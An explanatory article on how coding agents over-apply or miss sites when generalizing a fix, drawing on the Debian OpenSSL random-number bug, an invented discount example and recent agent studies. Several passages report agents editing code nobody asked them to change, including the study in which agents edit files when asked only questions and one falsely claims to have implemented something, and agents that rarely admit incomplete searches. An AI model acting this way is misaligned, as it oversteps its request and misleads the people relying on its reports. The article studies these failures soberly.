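# Blast radius when coding agents apply one fix across a codebase

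## How one correct fix becomes many errors

A codebase is the source code from which an organization builds its software. Much of it consists of functions, which are named pieces of code that other code can run. Each place where code runs a function is a call site, and a widely used function in a large codebase may have hundreds of them, written over many years by people who never met. Programmers also keep a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results, but it can catch errors only in behavior that somebody thought to test.

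A coding agent is a language model that searches, edits and runs code over many steps with little or no human direction. After repairing one fault, an agent often generalizes the fix by looking for similar code and making the same change there, as a conscientious programmer would. This can go wrong in two ways at a site, which is any place in the code where the fix applies or could apply. A missed site needed the fix and did not get it, so an old fault remains. Over-application is making the change at a site where it is unnecessary or wrong, and a wrong change puts a new fault into code that used to work.

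The damage from these errors depends on whether anyone notices them and on the blast radius of the change, which is how much code and data, and how many services and users, it can harm if it is wrong. A change is behavior-preserving if users can't observe any difference in what the program does. A silent semantic change alters what the program does without causing a compiler error or a failing test.

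Programmers were making wide edits long before coding agents existed, and they have developed methods for doing so. A codemod is a program that rewrites source code by a stated rule at every matching site. It can include a precondition, a test that a site must pass before the codemod rewrites it. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares what they do. Teams often split a very wide change into shards, small parts that they test and review separately. They may then use a staged rollout, releasing the change to a few less critical systems first and to the rest only if those keep working properly. Any of these methods can fail, and even refactoring tools, which are meant to restructure code without changing what it does, sometimes change it.

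### Two identical lines in Debian's OpenSSL

A well-documented case of over-application involves only two places in the code and no AI. OpenSSL is an encryption library that many programs share. Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, ships its own copy, sometimes with its own changes, and Ubuntu is built on Debian. According to Debian's *Bug#363516* (2006), a user asked on April 19, 2006, for a clean-up of OpenSSL's random number generator because of warnings from Valgrind, a tool that reports when a program reads memory before anything has written to it. Such reads often point to real bugs, but OpenSSL set off so many warnings that programmers could hardly find their own bugs among them.

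The warnings led to two lines in one file, which Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, prints side by side. Lines 247 and 467 both read:

`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

The instruction mixes the contents of `buf`, a stretch of memory, into the entropy pool, the store of unpredictable data that the generator uses to compute its output. Line 247 belongs to the function behind `RAND_add`, which programs use to put fresh unpredictable data into the pool, and there `buf` holds that data. Line 467 belongs to the function behind `RAND_bytes`, which returns random bytes. There the caller supplies `buf` to be filled, and the line mixes in whatever it already contains. Removing line 467 does almost no harm, but without line 247, `RAND_add` can't put the program's data into the pool.

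Both lines could trigger Valgrind warnings because some callers passed `RAND_add` a buffer that was only partly full. According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), the user who filed the report supplied a correct fix, but the maintainer argued that the bug must lie in `RAND_add` itself because other callers caused the same warning. In Cox's reconstruction, the `MD_Update` line looked like the place to repair because it was the only thing those callers had in common. OpenSSL's developers had also already made line 467 optional, with a switch for people using a similar tool called Purify. This suggested that the other copy of the line was dispensable too, and nothing in the text of the two lines contradicts that inference.

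The maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, did not go ahead without asking. On May 1, 2006 he posted both lines to an OpenSSL mailing list and suggested commenting them out, which turns them into notes that the compiler skips. He added that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG", the random number generator. His message gave the file and the line numbers but not the names of the two functions. One reply, from an openssl.org address, read "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second correspondent wrote that the Purify switch had silenced the warnings for him, and he too favored leaving the uninitialized memory out. Roeckx never submitted an actual patch to OpenSSL, a step that Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, thinks would probably have drawn more attention. Debian closed the report on May 14 as fixed in version 0.9.8b-1. (Debian's later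 security advisory, Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, gives a different starting point for the fault: version 0.9.8c-1, uploaded on September 17, 2006.)

*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that from then on `RAND_add` mixed in the length of the data it received but not the data itself. `RAND_add` also kept raising its estimate of the pool's unpredictability, so `RAND_bytes`, which returns an error when that estimate is too low, kept returning bytes. The only unpredictable input left was the process ID, a number Linux gives each running program, which by default stays below 32,768. According to the Debian Wiki, there were 32,767 possible streams of random numbers per processor architecture, and 98,301 across the three kinds of architecture that gave different results. An attacker could generate all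 the corresponding key pairs in hours to days, then find a victim's public key among them and get the matching private key.

Cox doubted that a better test suite would have caught the bug. In the comments under his article, he wrote that the generator would have passed any single-process randomness test he could imagine. Each stream of numbers looked random by itself, and the fault showed only when somebody compared the output of two machines and found that it matched. He also argued that the process ID helped hide the bug, since people would have noticed much sooner if the generator had given identical output every time.

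Duplicate keys finally came to light. In *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability*, Palmer (2024) recalls that in the first days of May 2008 some users of GitHub, then a young code-hosting site, could get into other users' repositories. Two strangers turned out to have the same key, and then so did another two. Palmer had patched GitHub's login software a few weeks before, so his patch was the first suspect. Debian announced the real cause on May 13 and credited Luciano Bello with finding it. By his own account, Bello came across it while generating many primes. At least one other person says he found the fault nearly a year earlier and did not report it (*I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug*, 2024).

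Restoring the line was easy, but keys that already existed stayed weak. Weimer told users to recreate every key generated by an affected version, including those for remote login, private networks and web certificates. Some machines that had never run Debian were also exposed, because people copy their public keys to the servers they log in to. Edge reports that the Debian project suspended key logins on its own machines and reset all passwords. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found weak certificates on 751. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% still were almost six months later. Weak keys were still being found years later. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, cites a 2013 count of 31,111 login servers with Debian's weak keys, 0.34% of those using the common RSA type. Böck (2024), in *16 years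 of CVE-2008-0166*, found 855 among 355,055 keys that domains publish for signing email, with cisco.com and oracle.com among the affected hosts. That last count overstates the spread somewhat, since 777 of the 855 records held the same key, and most of those pointed to a single company.

People have argued ever since about who was at fault. In *The perils of security tools* (2008), Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team concluded that one should "never fix a bug you don't understand" and that Debian should have sent its change to OpenSSL. He seems right about sending the change, but his rule is less helpful than it sounds, because Roeckx knew he did not understand the code, said so, and asked people who should have understood it. Cox calls the episode a failure of process. One of his readers objected that the reply from openssl.org might have approved the removal only for debugging, and Cox conceded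 that the exchange can be read that way.

Perhaps the most telling account is Hudson's *The actual change* (2008), written the day after the announcement. Hudson had handled vulnerability responses for a security company's products, and he already knew that the patch contained a disastrous error. Yet when he first read the diff, which showed the changed lines with a little of the surrounding code, he did not notice that the two lines were in different contexts, and he had to look at the whole file to see it.

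Debian restored line 247 but left line 467 out. In 2013 a user showed that two processes forked from the same parent, and given the same recycled process ID, got identical random bytes on Debian. When he rebuilt the library without the patch, they got different bytes. Roeckx (2013), in *Valgrind patch leftovers*, replied that nothing was wrong with the patch, because a program that forks should reseed its generator and leftover memory may contain no randomness. He has a point about security, but the user's test shows that even removing line 467, the harmless half of the change, did not strictly preserve the library's behavior.

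### An invented example: 240 calls to `get_discount`

With two sites, a person can at least compare them by eye. A coding agent may make the same edit at hundreds, and an invented example shows what can happen then. An online shop, written in the language Python, has a function `get_discount(c)`. It returns the discount of customer `c` as a fraction, such as 0.1 for ten percent. When no record is available it returns `None`, Python's marker for the absence of a value. One page of the shop works out a price like this:

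`price * (1 - get_discount(c))`

When a customer has no record, `get_discount(c)` returns `None`, and the page crashes because Python can't subtract `None` from 1. A coding agent investigates the crash and changes the call to `get_discount(c) or 0`. Python's `or` returns the value on its right when the value on its left is `None`, zero or empty, so the discount becomes 0. The page now loads and the customer gets no discount, so the change is correct for that page.

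The agent then searches the codebase, finds 240 calls to `get_discount` in all, and makes the same edit at every one. At 12 of them the code now reads:

```
d = get_discount(c) or 0
if d is None:
    retry()
```

The shop keeps its discount records on another machine, which is sometimes slow to answer. Whoever wrote the code at those 12 sites knew that `None` could mean either that a customer has no discount or that the customer's record has not arrived yet, and the program was supposed to try again. After the edit, `d` can never be `None`, so the retry never runs and customers with a late record pay full price. The program doesn't crash, because Python allows a number to be compared with `None`.

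The test suite also passes. The shop's programmers replaced `get_discount` in the tests with a stand-in (a mock or stub) that always returns a value, so that the tests would run fast and not depend on the other machine. Adding `or 0` makes no difference when there is a value, so every test gives the same result as before. Someone checking the shop by hand would probably see correct prices too, unless a record happened to be late at that moment.

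If the edit does no harm at the other 228 sites, the agent has made one mistake, about what `None` means, and the shop has 12 faults. As in OpenSSL, the edited text looks the same everywhere, and the difference between a safe site and an unsafe one is in the surrounding code.

### Size and reach

The agent's edit is 240 lines long, probably spread over many files. The agent could have changed just one line inside `get_discount` so that the function returned 0 instead of `None`. That edit would also have stopped the crash and disabled the same 12 retries, but a reviewer would have seen a one-line diff that showed none of the 12 sites. The change would also have affected every call that programmers added later.

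The size of an edit, meaning how much text it alters, is different from its reach, meaning how much running software can behave differently because of it. Correctly renaming a variable in 500 files is a huge edit with no reach, whereas changing one line in a shared function can affect every caller. At a company where many services run on common code, a single commit (one recorded set of edits) may affect many of them. Reviewers can see an edit's size at a glance, but to estimate its reach they have to find out what calls the code and how those callers use the result.

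Debian's harmful change disabled one line of code. The Debian Wiki lists about 25 programs and protocols that used the resulting keys, including the Apache web server, several mail servers, OpenVPN and the anonymity network Tor, though nobody had changed their source code. A fault also affects whatever the software produces before it is fixed. Debian could restore its line in an afternoon, but weak keys stayed in use for years. Similarly, undoing the agent's edit in the invented shop would not refund any customers.

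### Independent slips and shared errors

Carelessness, which people often worry about in wide edits, can easily cause an error somewhere but is very unlikely to cause many at once. Suppose the agent in the invented example understands `None` perfectly well but has a 0.5% chance of botching the edit at each of the 240 sites, independently of the others. The expected number of errors is 240 × 0.005 = 1.2. The chance that all 240 edits are correct is 0.995^240, or about 0.30, so the chance of at least one error is about 70%. Twelve or more errors would occur in only about one in 200 million such changes.

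An agent that never slips can still make errors if it assumes that `None` always means "no discount". It carries out the edit as intended at all 240 sites, but the edit is wrong at the 12 where `None` can also mean "not yet". These errors have a common cause, so they occur together, and the 0.5% figure doesn't apply to them.

The average number of errors can be the same despite this difference. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent holds the mistaken belief. (Like the 0.5%, this figure is illustrative, not measured.) The expected number of errors is then 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, the same as for the careless agent, but this agent makes no errors in 90% of wide changes and twelve in the other 10%. Five wide changes in a row without an error would be weaker evidence of reliability than a team might think, since this agent would achieve that about 59% of the time.

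Slips and shared misunderstandings also need different remedies. More care at each site reduces slips, and halving the slip rate halves the expected number of errors. Care does little about a shared misunderstanding, because an agent that rereads its 240 edits with the same belief will approve them all again. More tests don't help either if they use the same stand-in, which repeats the agent's mistake by never returning `None`. Information from outside does help, such as a test in which the record arrives late, or a reader who asks why anyone wrote `retry()`.

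One advantage of shared errors over slips is that they follow a pattern. A programmer who finds one of the 12 faulty sites can search for every other place where the code compares the result of `get_discount` with `None`, and will probably find them all within minutes. Finding one slip doesn't help locate the next. Debian's weak keys were also traceable because they all came from one small set of possibilities. Debian could therefore publish a program that checked keys against a list, although people still had to run it and replace the weak keys it found.

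## Finding the places that need the same fix

The search for comparisons with `None` finds the invented shop's 12 faulty sites after the edit. If the agent had run this search before editing, it would have left those sites out. It had no reason to do so because it was looking for calls to a function, not places with a particular fault.

A more careful procedure starts with a statement of why the original code was wrong. The shop's page crashed because it did arithmetic with `None`, and `or 0` was the right repair because on that page `None` meant that the customer had no discount. From this the agent can derive what must be true of any other site that needs the same fix:

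1. `get_discount` can return `None` there.
2. The code uses the result as a number without checking it first.
3. A missing record means that the customer has no discount.

Next the agent lists the candidates, and it is better to include too many than too few. It then groups them by context, meaning what the surrounding code does with the result. For each group, it decides whether to make the edit, leave the code alone, or review its candidates one at a time.

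Google has used much the same procedure on a large scale. Its advertising business identifies users, merchants and campaigns by numbers, many of which it originally stored in 32 bits, enough for about 2.1 billion. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the move to 64 bits, with examples from an imaginary toy shop. Developers had earlier spent around two years migrating one such number by hand, searching the code with regular expressions, which match patterns in text. A pattern for the field `toy_id` also matches an unrelated field, `toy_id_processed`. A pattern for `getToyId` finds the line `firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31)`, but the match doesn't show that 31, the position of the top bit in a 32-bit number, has to become 63, and the compiler accepts the line unchanged.

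The newer system starts from Kythe, an index of Google's whole codebase. It collects every direct reference to the number, then every reference to those references, and so on, up to five steps away. Ziftci and colleagues make this list too broad on purpose because they would rather discard a location than miss one. Automatic checks then identify locations that certainly need the change, such as a test that still uses a small number, and locations that certainly don't, such as the first line of a class. A language model receives the locations that certainly need the change and the doubtful ones that refer to the number, and developers look at the remaining doubtful ones. The search stops at five steps because beyond that the list grows quickly and yields little. It may therefore miss some references, and Google relies on tests and sometimes a slow release to catch them.

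### Text, syntax trees and indexes of callers

Text search tools such as grep and ripgrep look for a string of characters. They need no preparation and work on any file. In most codebases, a search for `get_discount` would also bring up comments that mention the function, longer names such as `get_discount_code`, and unrelated functions with the same name. It would miss calls that don't use the full name. For example, if a Python file imports the function with `from pricing import get_discount as gd`, the search finds the import line but not the calls to `gd(c)` below it.

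A syntax-tree search parses each file into a tree of its grammatical parts, and tools such as ast-grep match patterns against that tree. They can skip comments and strings, and they can find calls used in a particular way, such as those whose result the code subtracts from something. But the tree doesn't connect a name with its definition, so if two classes each have a method called `get_discount`, calls to the two look the same. The search also misses calls made under a new name and files the parser can't read.

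A semantic index records which definition each name refers to, so it can separate two functions with the same name and follow a renamed import. A language server does this for one project, usually to support a code editor, and agents can query it too. The index leaves out comments and ordinary strings by design. In a language like Python, it also misses some calls because a program may choose which function to run at runtime.

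An index can also be incomplete without any warning. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, used the language server pyright to find references to functions in the Python library requests. A query that should have returned 14 references returned only 1 until Xu opened all the source files in the server, and waiting 40 seconds made no difference. Another server found 5.

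Once an agent starts editing, code-search tools can also give it a mix of old and new information. In *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, Shi (2026) renamed a function, updated its caller and immediately queried three such tools. Two of them combined the new source text with the old record of which function calls which, each in all 30 of its trials. The third, which Shi had designed to prevent this, never did. Shi timed the queries to coincide with the update, so the test doesn't show how often agents run into the problem in ordinary work. An agent can largely avoid it by listing every place that needs the fix before making the first edit.

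An agent can use more than one search method. *Mjolnir* (2026), a system that looks for security holes in firmware, gives its agents ripgrep, ast-grep and a tool for looking up definitions. But agents don't always use the tools they have. In a pilot with 20 bug-fixing tasks, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) found that an agent with an optional tool for tracing calls mostly used grep. In Xu's tests, three Claude models almost never used the language server to find the file behind a bug report, but they used it about half the time when asked to list every caller of a function. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) recommends telling the agent explicitly when to use each tool.

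### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how good a list of sites is. Precision is the share of listed sites that really need the fix, and recall is the share of sites needing the fix that are on the list. If N is the set of sites that need it and L is the list, then

precision = |N ∩ L| / |L|  and  recall = |N ∩ L| / |N|

where N ∩ L contains the sites in both sets and the bars count them. When an agent edits everything on its list, over-application lowers precision and missed sites lower recall.

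Suppose that 228 of the 240 calls in the invented shop need the fix. An agent that edits all 240 has a precision of 228/240 = 0.95 and a recall of 1. A second agent edits only 180 sites, all of which need the fix, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 180/228, or about 0.79. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The first agent scores 0.97 and the second 0.88, even though the first has disabled 12 working retries. The second has broken nothing, but it has left 48 places that still crash when a customer has no record. F1 treats wrong edits and missed ones as equally bad, but in this shop wrong edits are worse because people notice a crash much sooner than a small overcharge.

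Xu measured both numbers for lists of callers, using five functions from requests and the model Claude Opus 4.8. The agent's precision was 0.76 with text search alone and 1.00 with the language server alone. Recall was about the same, at 0.67 and 0.66. Xu took pyright's own references as the correct answers, which makes the perfect precision less impressive. It is more worrying that the agent missed about a third of the references with either tool, which Xu attributes to a lack of thoroughness. The study is small, and its clearest finding is that the advantage of an index depends on the name being searched for. In another codebase, text search had a precision of 1.00 for the distinctive `decodeBase64` but only 0.07 for `parseAccept`.

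Text search works better than a language server for some edits. When Xu had the agent rename six functions throughout the requests codebase, it succeeded in every run with text search. With the language server, it succeeded in 67% of runs, or 83% when the server also returned the surrounding lines. One rename failed with both versions of the server because the old name remained in a comment.

Xu's precision measures only whether an item on the list is a reference to the function. A perfect index of the invented shop would return exactly the 240 calls to `get_discount`. Its precision would be 1.00 as a list of calls, but 0.95 as a list of places that need `or 0`.

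### Four agents on 404 scattered bugs

To repair a real bug, an agent has to both find the sites and edit them correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolyHunk, a collection of 404 bugs that developers fixed with at least two hunks, where a hunk is a continuous stretch of changed lines in a diff. Of these bugs, 372 came from Java projects and 32 from Python. Four coding agents tried every bug once, for a total of 1,616 runs: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5, Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-coder-flash. The agents could run the tests, and a repair counted as successful if all of them passed at the end.

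The study measures dispersion in two ways. One is a set of five classes based on distance, from hunks within a single method or class to hunks scattered across the whole repository (a project's stored code and its history). The other is a number called hunk divergence:

divergence = ln(n) × average dissimilarity of all pairs of hunks

Here n is the number of hunks, and the dissimilarity of two hunks depends on their wording, their syntax trees and whether they are in the same file. Because of the factor ln(n), a repair that repeats similar edits in many files can get a high score.

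| Agent | Edited every file the developer edited | All tests passed | Passed, closest hunks (65 bugs) | Passed, most scattered hunks (15 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 66% | 93% | 100% | 87% |
| Codex | 75% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| Gemini CLI | 49% | 43% | 49% | 33% |
| Qwen Code | 40% | 27% | 25% | 13% |

All four agents did worst, or nearly worst, on the most scattered bugs, but repair rates did not fall evenly from class to class. Claude Code and Codex both repaired 92% of the second most scattered class. The most scattered class has only 15 bugs, so the gap between 87% and 73% is two bugs. Divergence was more consistent, with a higher median among failed repairs than among successful ones for every agent.

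The first two columns of figures show that Claude Code repaired 93% of the bugs but edited every file the developer had edited in only 66%. Part of the gap is harmless, because a bug often has more than one good repair. In one case the developer fixed a possible crash by changing three files, while Claude Code added a check inside one of them. But the gap would also appear if the agent missed a place that needed the fix and no test covered it. Nashid and colleagues say it remains unclear how many of the passing repairs are equivalent to the developers'.

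All four agents failed to fix the same twelve bugs. The most dispersed of these, JacksonDatabind_103, requires similar changes in many places, including replacing `e.getMessage()` with `ClassUtil.exceptionMessage(e)`. The developer's fix has 26 hunks in 16 files and a divergence of 1.6. No agent made the changes everywhere they were needed. Claude Code edited 3 of the 16 files. Codex edited four files, two of them the wrong ones. Gemini CLI made 51 hunks in a single file. Nashid and colleagues count Qwen Code's attempt as partial too, although it left no valid patch after 86 tool calls.

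A partial edit can be worse than none. Fixing another bug, Closure_157, involves three files that must represent certain names consistently. Claude Code and Codex each changed two of them and got most of the failing tests to pass (all 12 in Claude Code's case), but both also broke two tests that had passed before. Those tests belonged to the third file, which still relied on the old form. Nashid and colleagues advise agents to treat a new failure in code they haven't touched as a sign of a missed site. They mainly recommend listing all the call sites first, through search or program analysis, and checking at the end that the agent has dealt with every one.

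### Newer agents, wider tasks

The models in that study date from 2025. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 120 real tasks, half bug fixes and half new features, each requiring changes in two or three repositories. The best of seven combinations of agent and model, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol, completed 42.5% of the tasks. It got at least one repository right in 83% of them, so most of its failures were partly correct.

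Wang and colleagues read the 69 tasks this agent failed. In 38% the agent didn't recognize that some repository needed a change, and in 3% it recognized this but never made the change. In the remaining 59% it edited every repository it had to, but the result was still wrong. Some of these runs fixed one repository fully and another only in part. In one run, part of a monitoring system called Sentry had to send structured information about an error to another part. The agent made both parts use a plain string instead, and its own tests passed because they also used strings.

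Of the 120 tasks, the 24 that come closest to generalizing a fix involve several repositories that each need their own version of the same fix or feature. One of these tasks asked for the same feature in Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby libraries. The agent wrote the Go version and didn't change the other two libraries. When Wang and colleagues ran the agent separately on each library with the same instructions, it completed all three.

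However, separate runs help mainly when the agent has skipped a repository altogether. They succeeded on 60% of the failed repositories that the joint run had left untouched, but on only 9% of those it had edited. On 89 tasks that the researchers tried both ways, the agent completed 36 in joint runs and 32 in separate ones, and the separate runs took about three times as many requests to the model. In separate runs, the agent also lost the chance to compare related code. In a task on Symfony, a PHP framework, the joint run compared two implementations that were supposed to behave alike and corrected a difference between them, while the separate runs left errors in both.

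In *CHAINSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) studied how missed sites affect later work. They collected 100 series of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, and had agents with seven different models fix each series in order. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from the developers' repairs of the earlier bugs, but only 36.5% when it started from the agent's own earlier edits. Nearly half of the failures they examined on second and third bugs (318 of 663) were on bugs the same agent could fix when it started from the developers' repairs. Where they could trace such a failure to a single shared file, the earlier repair had left out edits about nine times as often as it had made excessive ones. In one series from the medical imaging project MONAI, the developer's repair covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report.

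The nine-to-one ratio probably understates how common over-application is. Jin and colleagues use the developer's repair as the standard, so an agent that skips optional cleanup counts as under-editing, even if nobody could have guessed from the bug report that a later test would depend on that cleanup. Their method also starts from failing tests, so it would miss an unnecessary edit that changes a price or disables a retry without failing a test.

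The studies use different bugs and tests, so it is hard to say exactly how much agents have improved since 2025. The best agent in WideSWE no longer fails mainly by leaving whole areas untouched, though this still accounts for more than a third of its failures. ChainSWE compares edits file by file and shows that an agent can also reach the right repository but miss places inside it that need the fix.

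More recent models still have trouble finding every instance. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) asked agents to find every item of a certain kind in large collections, such as all the incorrect programs among thousands of contest entries. Recall was 63% for Codex with GPT-6.1-Sol, 70% for Codex with GPT-6-Astra and 82% for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. All three had F1 scores of about 93% on small samples, so poor judgment of single items doesn't explain the misses. The two Codex agents relied on text patterns and rarely acknowledged that their lists might be incomplete, even when they had looked at less than half of the collection. Finding a function's callers is easier, because an agent can search for the function's name. But some faults have no name to search for, such as the assumption that a record always arrives in time, and an agent looking for those faces much the same problem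 as the agents in this test.

### Sorting the 240 calls

A list made in advance reduces missed sites because the agent can compare its edits with the list and see which sites remain. Without one, the agent is likely to stop when the tests pass. But the list doesn't show which sites should stay as they are, and a list that deliberately includes too much contains many of these. An agent that treats every entry as a task will apply the fix to those sites too.

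Google's experience supports this. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same migration and the filters that removed false positives before the model received the list. In most cases a person still had to revert some of the model's changes because they were incorrect or unnecessary. Ziftci and colleagues added a check in which they show the model each file before and after the edit and ask it whether the change was necessary. That should help with careless additions, but less when the model repeats the misunderstanding that led to the edit.

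Better search can increase the damage. Nashid and colleagues gave Gemini CLI a search tool based on syntax trees and tried it on 82 of their bugs. With the tool, it repaired 47 bugs, up from 39 without it, but the average run left more tests failing than before. They suggest that the extra context led to more ambitious edits.

For the invented shop, then, the agent has to sort its 240 calls before it edits any of them. At the 12 sites with a retry, the comparison with `None` is on the following line, where a search for the function's name doesn't show it. A syntax-tree search can look for a variable that receives the result of `get_discount` and that the code later compares with `None`. Sorted in this way, 228 calls feed the result straight into arithmetic, as the original page did, and 12 check it for `None` first. (If some functions only passed the result on to their own callers, the agent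 would have to follow it there, as Google's system does. The invented shop has no such functions.)

The 12 calls fail the second condition because they never did arithmetic with `None`. They never had the fault, so the agent should leave them alone. The other 228 meet the second condition but may not meet the third. Zero isn't necessarily the right substitute at a site that would crash on `None`, and the 12 retries are evidence that somebody expected `None` to mean something else. The agent has to find out what that was before it edits the 228. Suppose it learns that the retries run while a customer's record may still be arriving, and that all the other calls run only after the other machine has answered. Then `or 0` is correct at all 228, and the agent could turn the three conditions into a rewrite rule. If one of those calls also ran early, it would need its own retry.

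## When agents change more than they were asked to

Sorting the candidates matters only if somebody wants the wider change. In the invented shop, the agent was asked only to fix a crash on a single page, but it made 239 other edits as well.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how readily agents act without being asked. They took 100 real sessions between a programmer and a coding agent and cut each one off partway. Another language model then took the programmer's place, made up the results of the agent's commands, and asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. GPT-5.6 Terra still edited files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." Some of these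 edits were minor; a person checked ten of the sessions and found that in three the model had changed only comments or documents.

In those sessions, any edit went beyond the request. When a user does ask for a repair, identifying the excess edits is harder and requires something to compare the patch with, such as the smallest repair that works, the project's tests, or a developer's patch for the same bug.

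### The smallest repair that works

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small errors into each of 400 short, working Python functions, so they knew that the smallest repair was to undo those errors. One function needed a change to a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, most of them to check the input and handle missing values. Both the one-line repair and GPT-5.4's repair pass the same five tests. Other models that reliably repaired this function added as few as two lines.

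When Zhu and colleagues added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible", average excess editing fell by about a third. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the models had not needed to rewrite so much to succeed.

### Taking a patch apart

Nobody knows the smallest repair for most real bugs. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026), therefore took finished patches apart to see which pieces the repair could do without. They used 7,660 successful runs of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that works with different models, here 18 of them. In 6,728 runs the agent had resolved an issue from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real tasks from Python projects. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five languages. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, has four steps:

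1. Replay the agent's edits on the original files, in order, and note which step of the run wrote each line. On SWE-bench Verified the result matched the submitted patch in 96.7% of runs, and the researchers left out the rest.
2. Split the patch into units. A unit is a block of changed lines that one can revert on its own, and a new file counts as one unit.
3. Revert one unit, keep everything else, and rerun the task's tests. If a test fails, the unit is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded.
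4. Put the unit back and do the same with the next one, then trace the unneeded units to the steps that wrote them.

The main measure is the share of code units that are needed:

necessity = needed code units / all code units

Goel and colleagues illustrate necessity with a function, `parse_date`, that raises an error on an empty string when it should return `None`. Suppose an agent's patch fixes this but also adds a check on the input's type and a debugging log line, and renames a variable. Only reverting the fix makes a test fail, so one of the four changes is necessary and the necessity is 1/4.

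On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which many reviewers would welcome. Only 21% were code. In code alone, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developer. On average, about 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with almost 14% in a developer's. On DeepSWE, both figures were a little over 20%.

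The 11% is a poor guide to wide changes because it is an average over patches. A successful patch with only one code unit always has a necessity of 1, since removing that unit removes the whole repair, and these small patches pull the average down. In a pool of 14,591 code units from SWE-bench Verified, the tests still passed without 3,753 of them, or about 26%.

Unneeded code usually changes how the program behaves, so reviewers can't skip it. For 3,559 of the unneeded units, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that called the changed code and printed the results, and the researchers ran them with and without the unit. In 89% of cases the program behaved differently, for example by raising or suppressing an error on an input close to the ones in the tests. Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code units as part of the fix itself, and only 154 while exploring or reproducing the problem, so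 most were not left over from debugging.

These results don't measure how often agents copy a fix to other sites. Each task asks for one repair or feature, and the tasks weren't chosen for faults that recur elsewhere. The study also leaves out failed runs, where a bad copy might have broken a test. The closest figure is the 2,607 of 14,591 code units, about 18%, that lay outside every function the developer had touched. Some of these may be copies of the fix, and others may be a different way to repair the bug. The method can't distinguish a good copy from a bad one at a site that no test covers, because it counts both as unneeded.

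### Why the comparison with developers reverses

When a unit of code counts as needed only if a test fails without it, agents write slightly less unneeded code than developers do. Goel and colleagues also tried a broader definition, which counts a unit as needed if a test fails without it or if it changes the program's behavior in the same way the developer's patch does. More code from both groups counts as needed under this definition, but agents now write more unneeded code than developers. A third rule counts a unit as needed if it changes the program's behavior at all.

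| A code unit counts as needed if, without it, | Developers' necessity | Agents' necessity |
|---|---|---|
| a test fails | 0.864 | 0.887 |
| a test fails, or the program loses behavior that the developer's patch also has | 0.970 | 0.925 |
| a test fails, or the program behaves differently in any way | 0.970 | 0.978 |

The stricter check uses the developer's own patch as the reference, so any behavior the developer added counts as needed, even if no test covers it. Untested behavior that an agent added counts only if the agent happened to make the same choice as the developer. Among the units first classed as unneeded that the researchers could check, 84% of the developers' were reclassified as needed, but only 35% of the agents' were.

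The reversal shows that agents' extra behavior often differs from what the developer chose, not that their extra code is worse. That difference is useful to know about if you trust the developer's judgment about the scope of the repair. Under the third rule, which gives developers no special credit, agents are very slightly ahead again.

### One optimization at several sites

Performance fixes offer a more direct count of copying. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 changes that six coding agents proposed to public GitHub projects to make the software faster. Of the 1,259 with file data, 582 changed several files for a single purpose. Among those whose full patches the researchers could get from GitHub, 124 (23%) made the same optimization at several sites, or about one in ten of all the performance fixes. These changes typically touched eight functions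 in four files, with only about ten changed lines per function.

One such change was made to Proto.Actor, a C# framework. The old code created a new random number generator in many places, and the agent replaced these with a single shared one, editing 16 files. In at least one place, callers can supply a seed, a starting value that makes the random sequence repeatable. The agent kept a separate generator for those callers, a distinction that careless copying could miss. The person who had run the agent merged the change into the project eight minutes after opening it. In another project, an agent stored the results of a repeated computation in five display functions, and a maintainer merged that change after 19 minutes without any human having commented on it.

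Qi and colleagues didn't record whether anyone had asked for the copies, so the one-in-ten rate at which agents repeated an optimization may include requested copies. The study also rebuilt and reran 30 merged fixes of all kinds. Fourteen changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention, and ten of those failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. For instance, one faster search missed a key if the program had inserted its keys in descending order. The researchers picked fixes that were easy to rebuild, so 14 in 30 is not a reliable rate. But an agent that copies a faulty optimization to eight functions may well copy the fault too.

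### One outdated file and many rewrites

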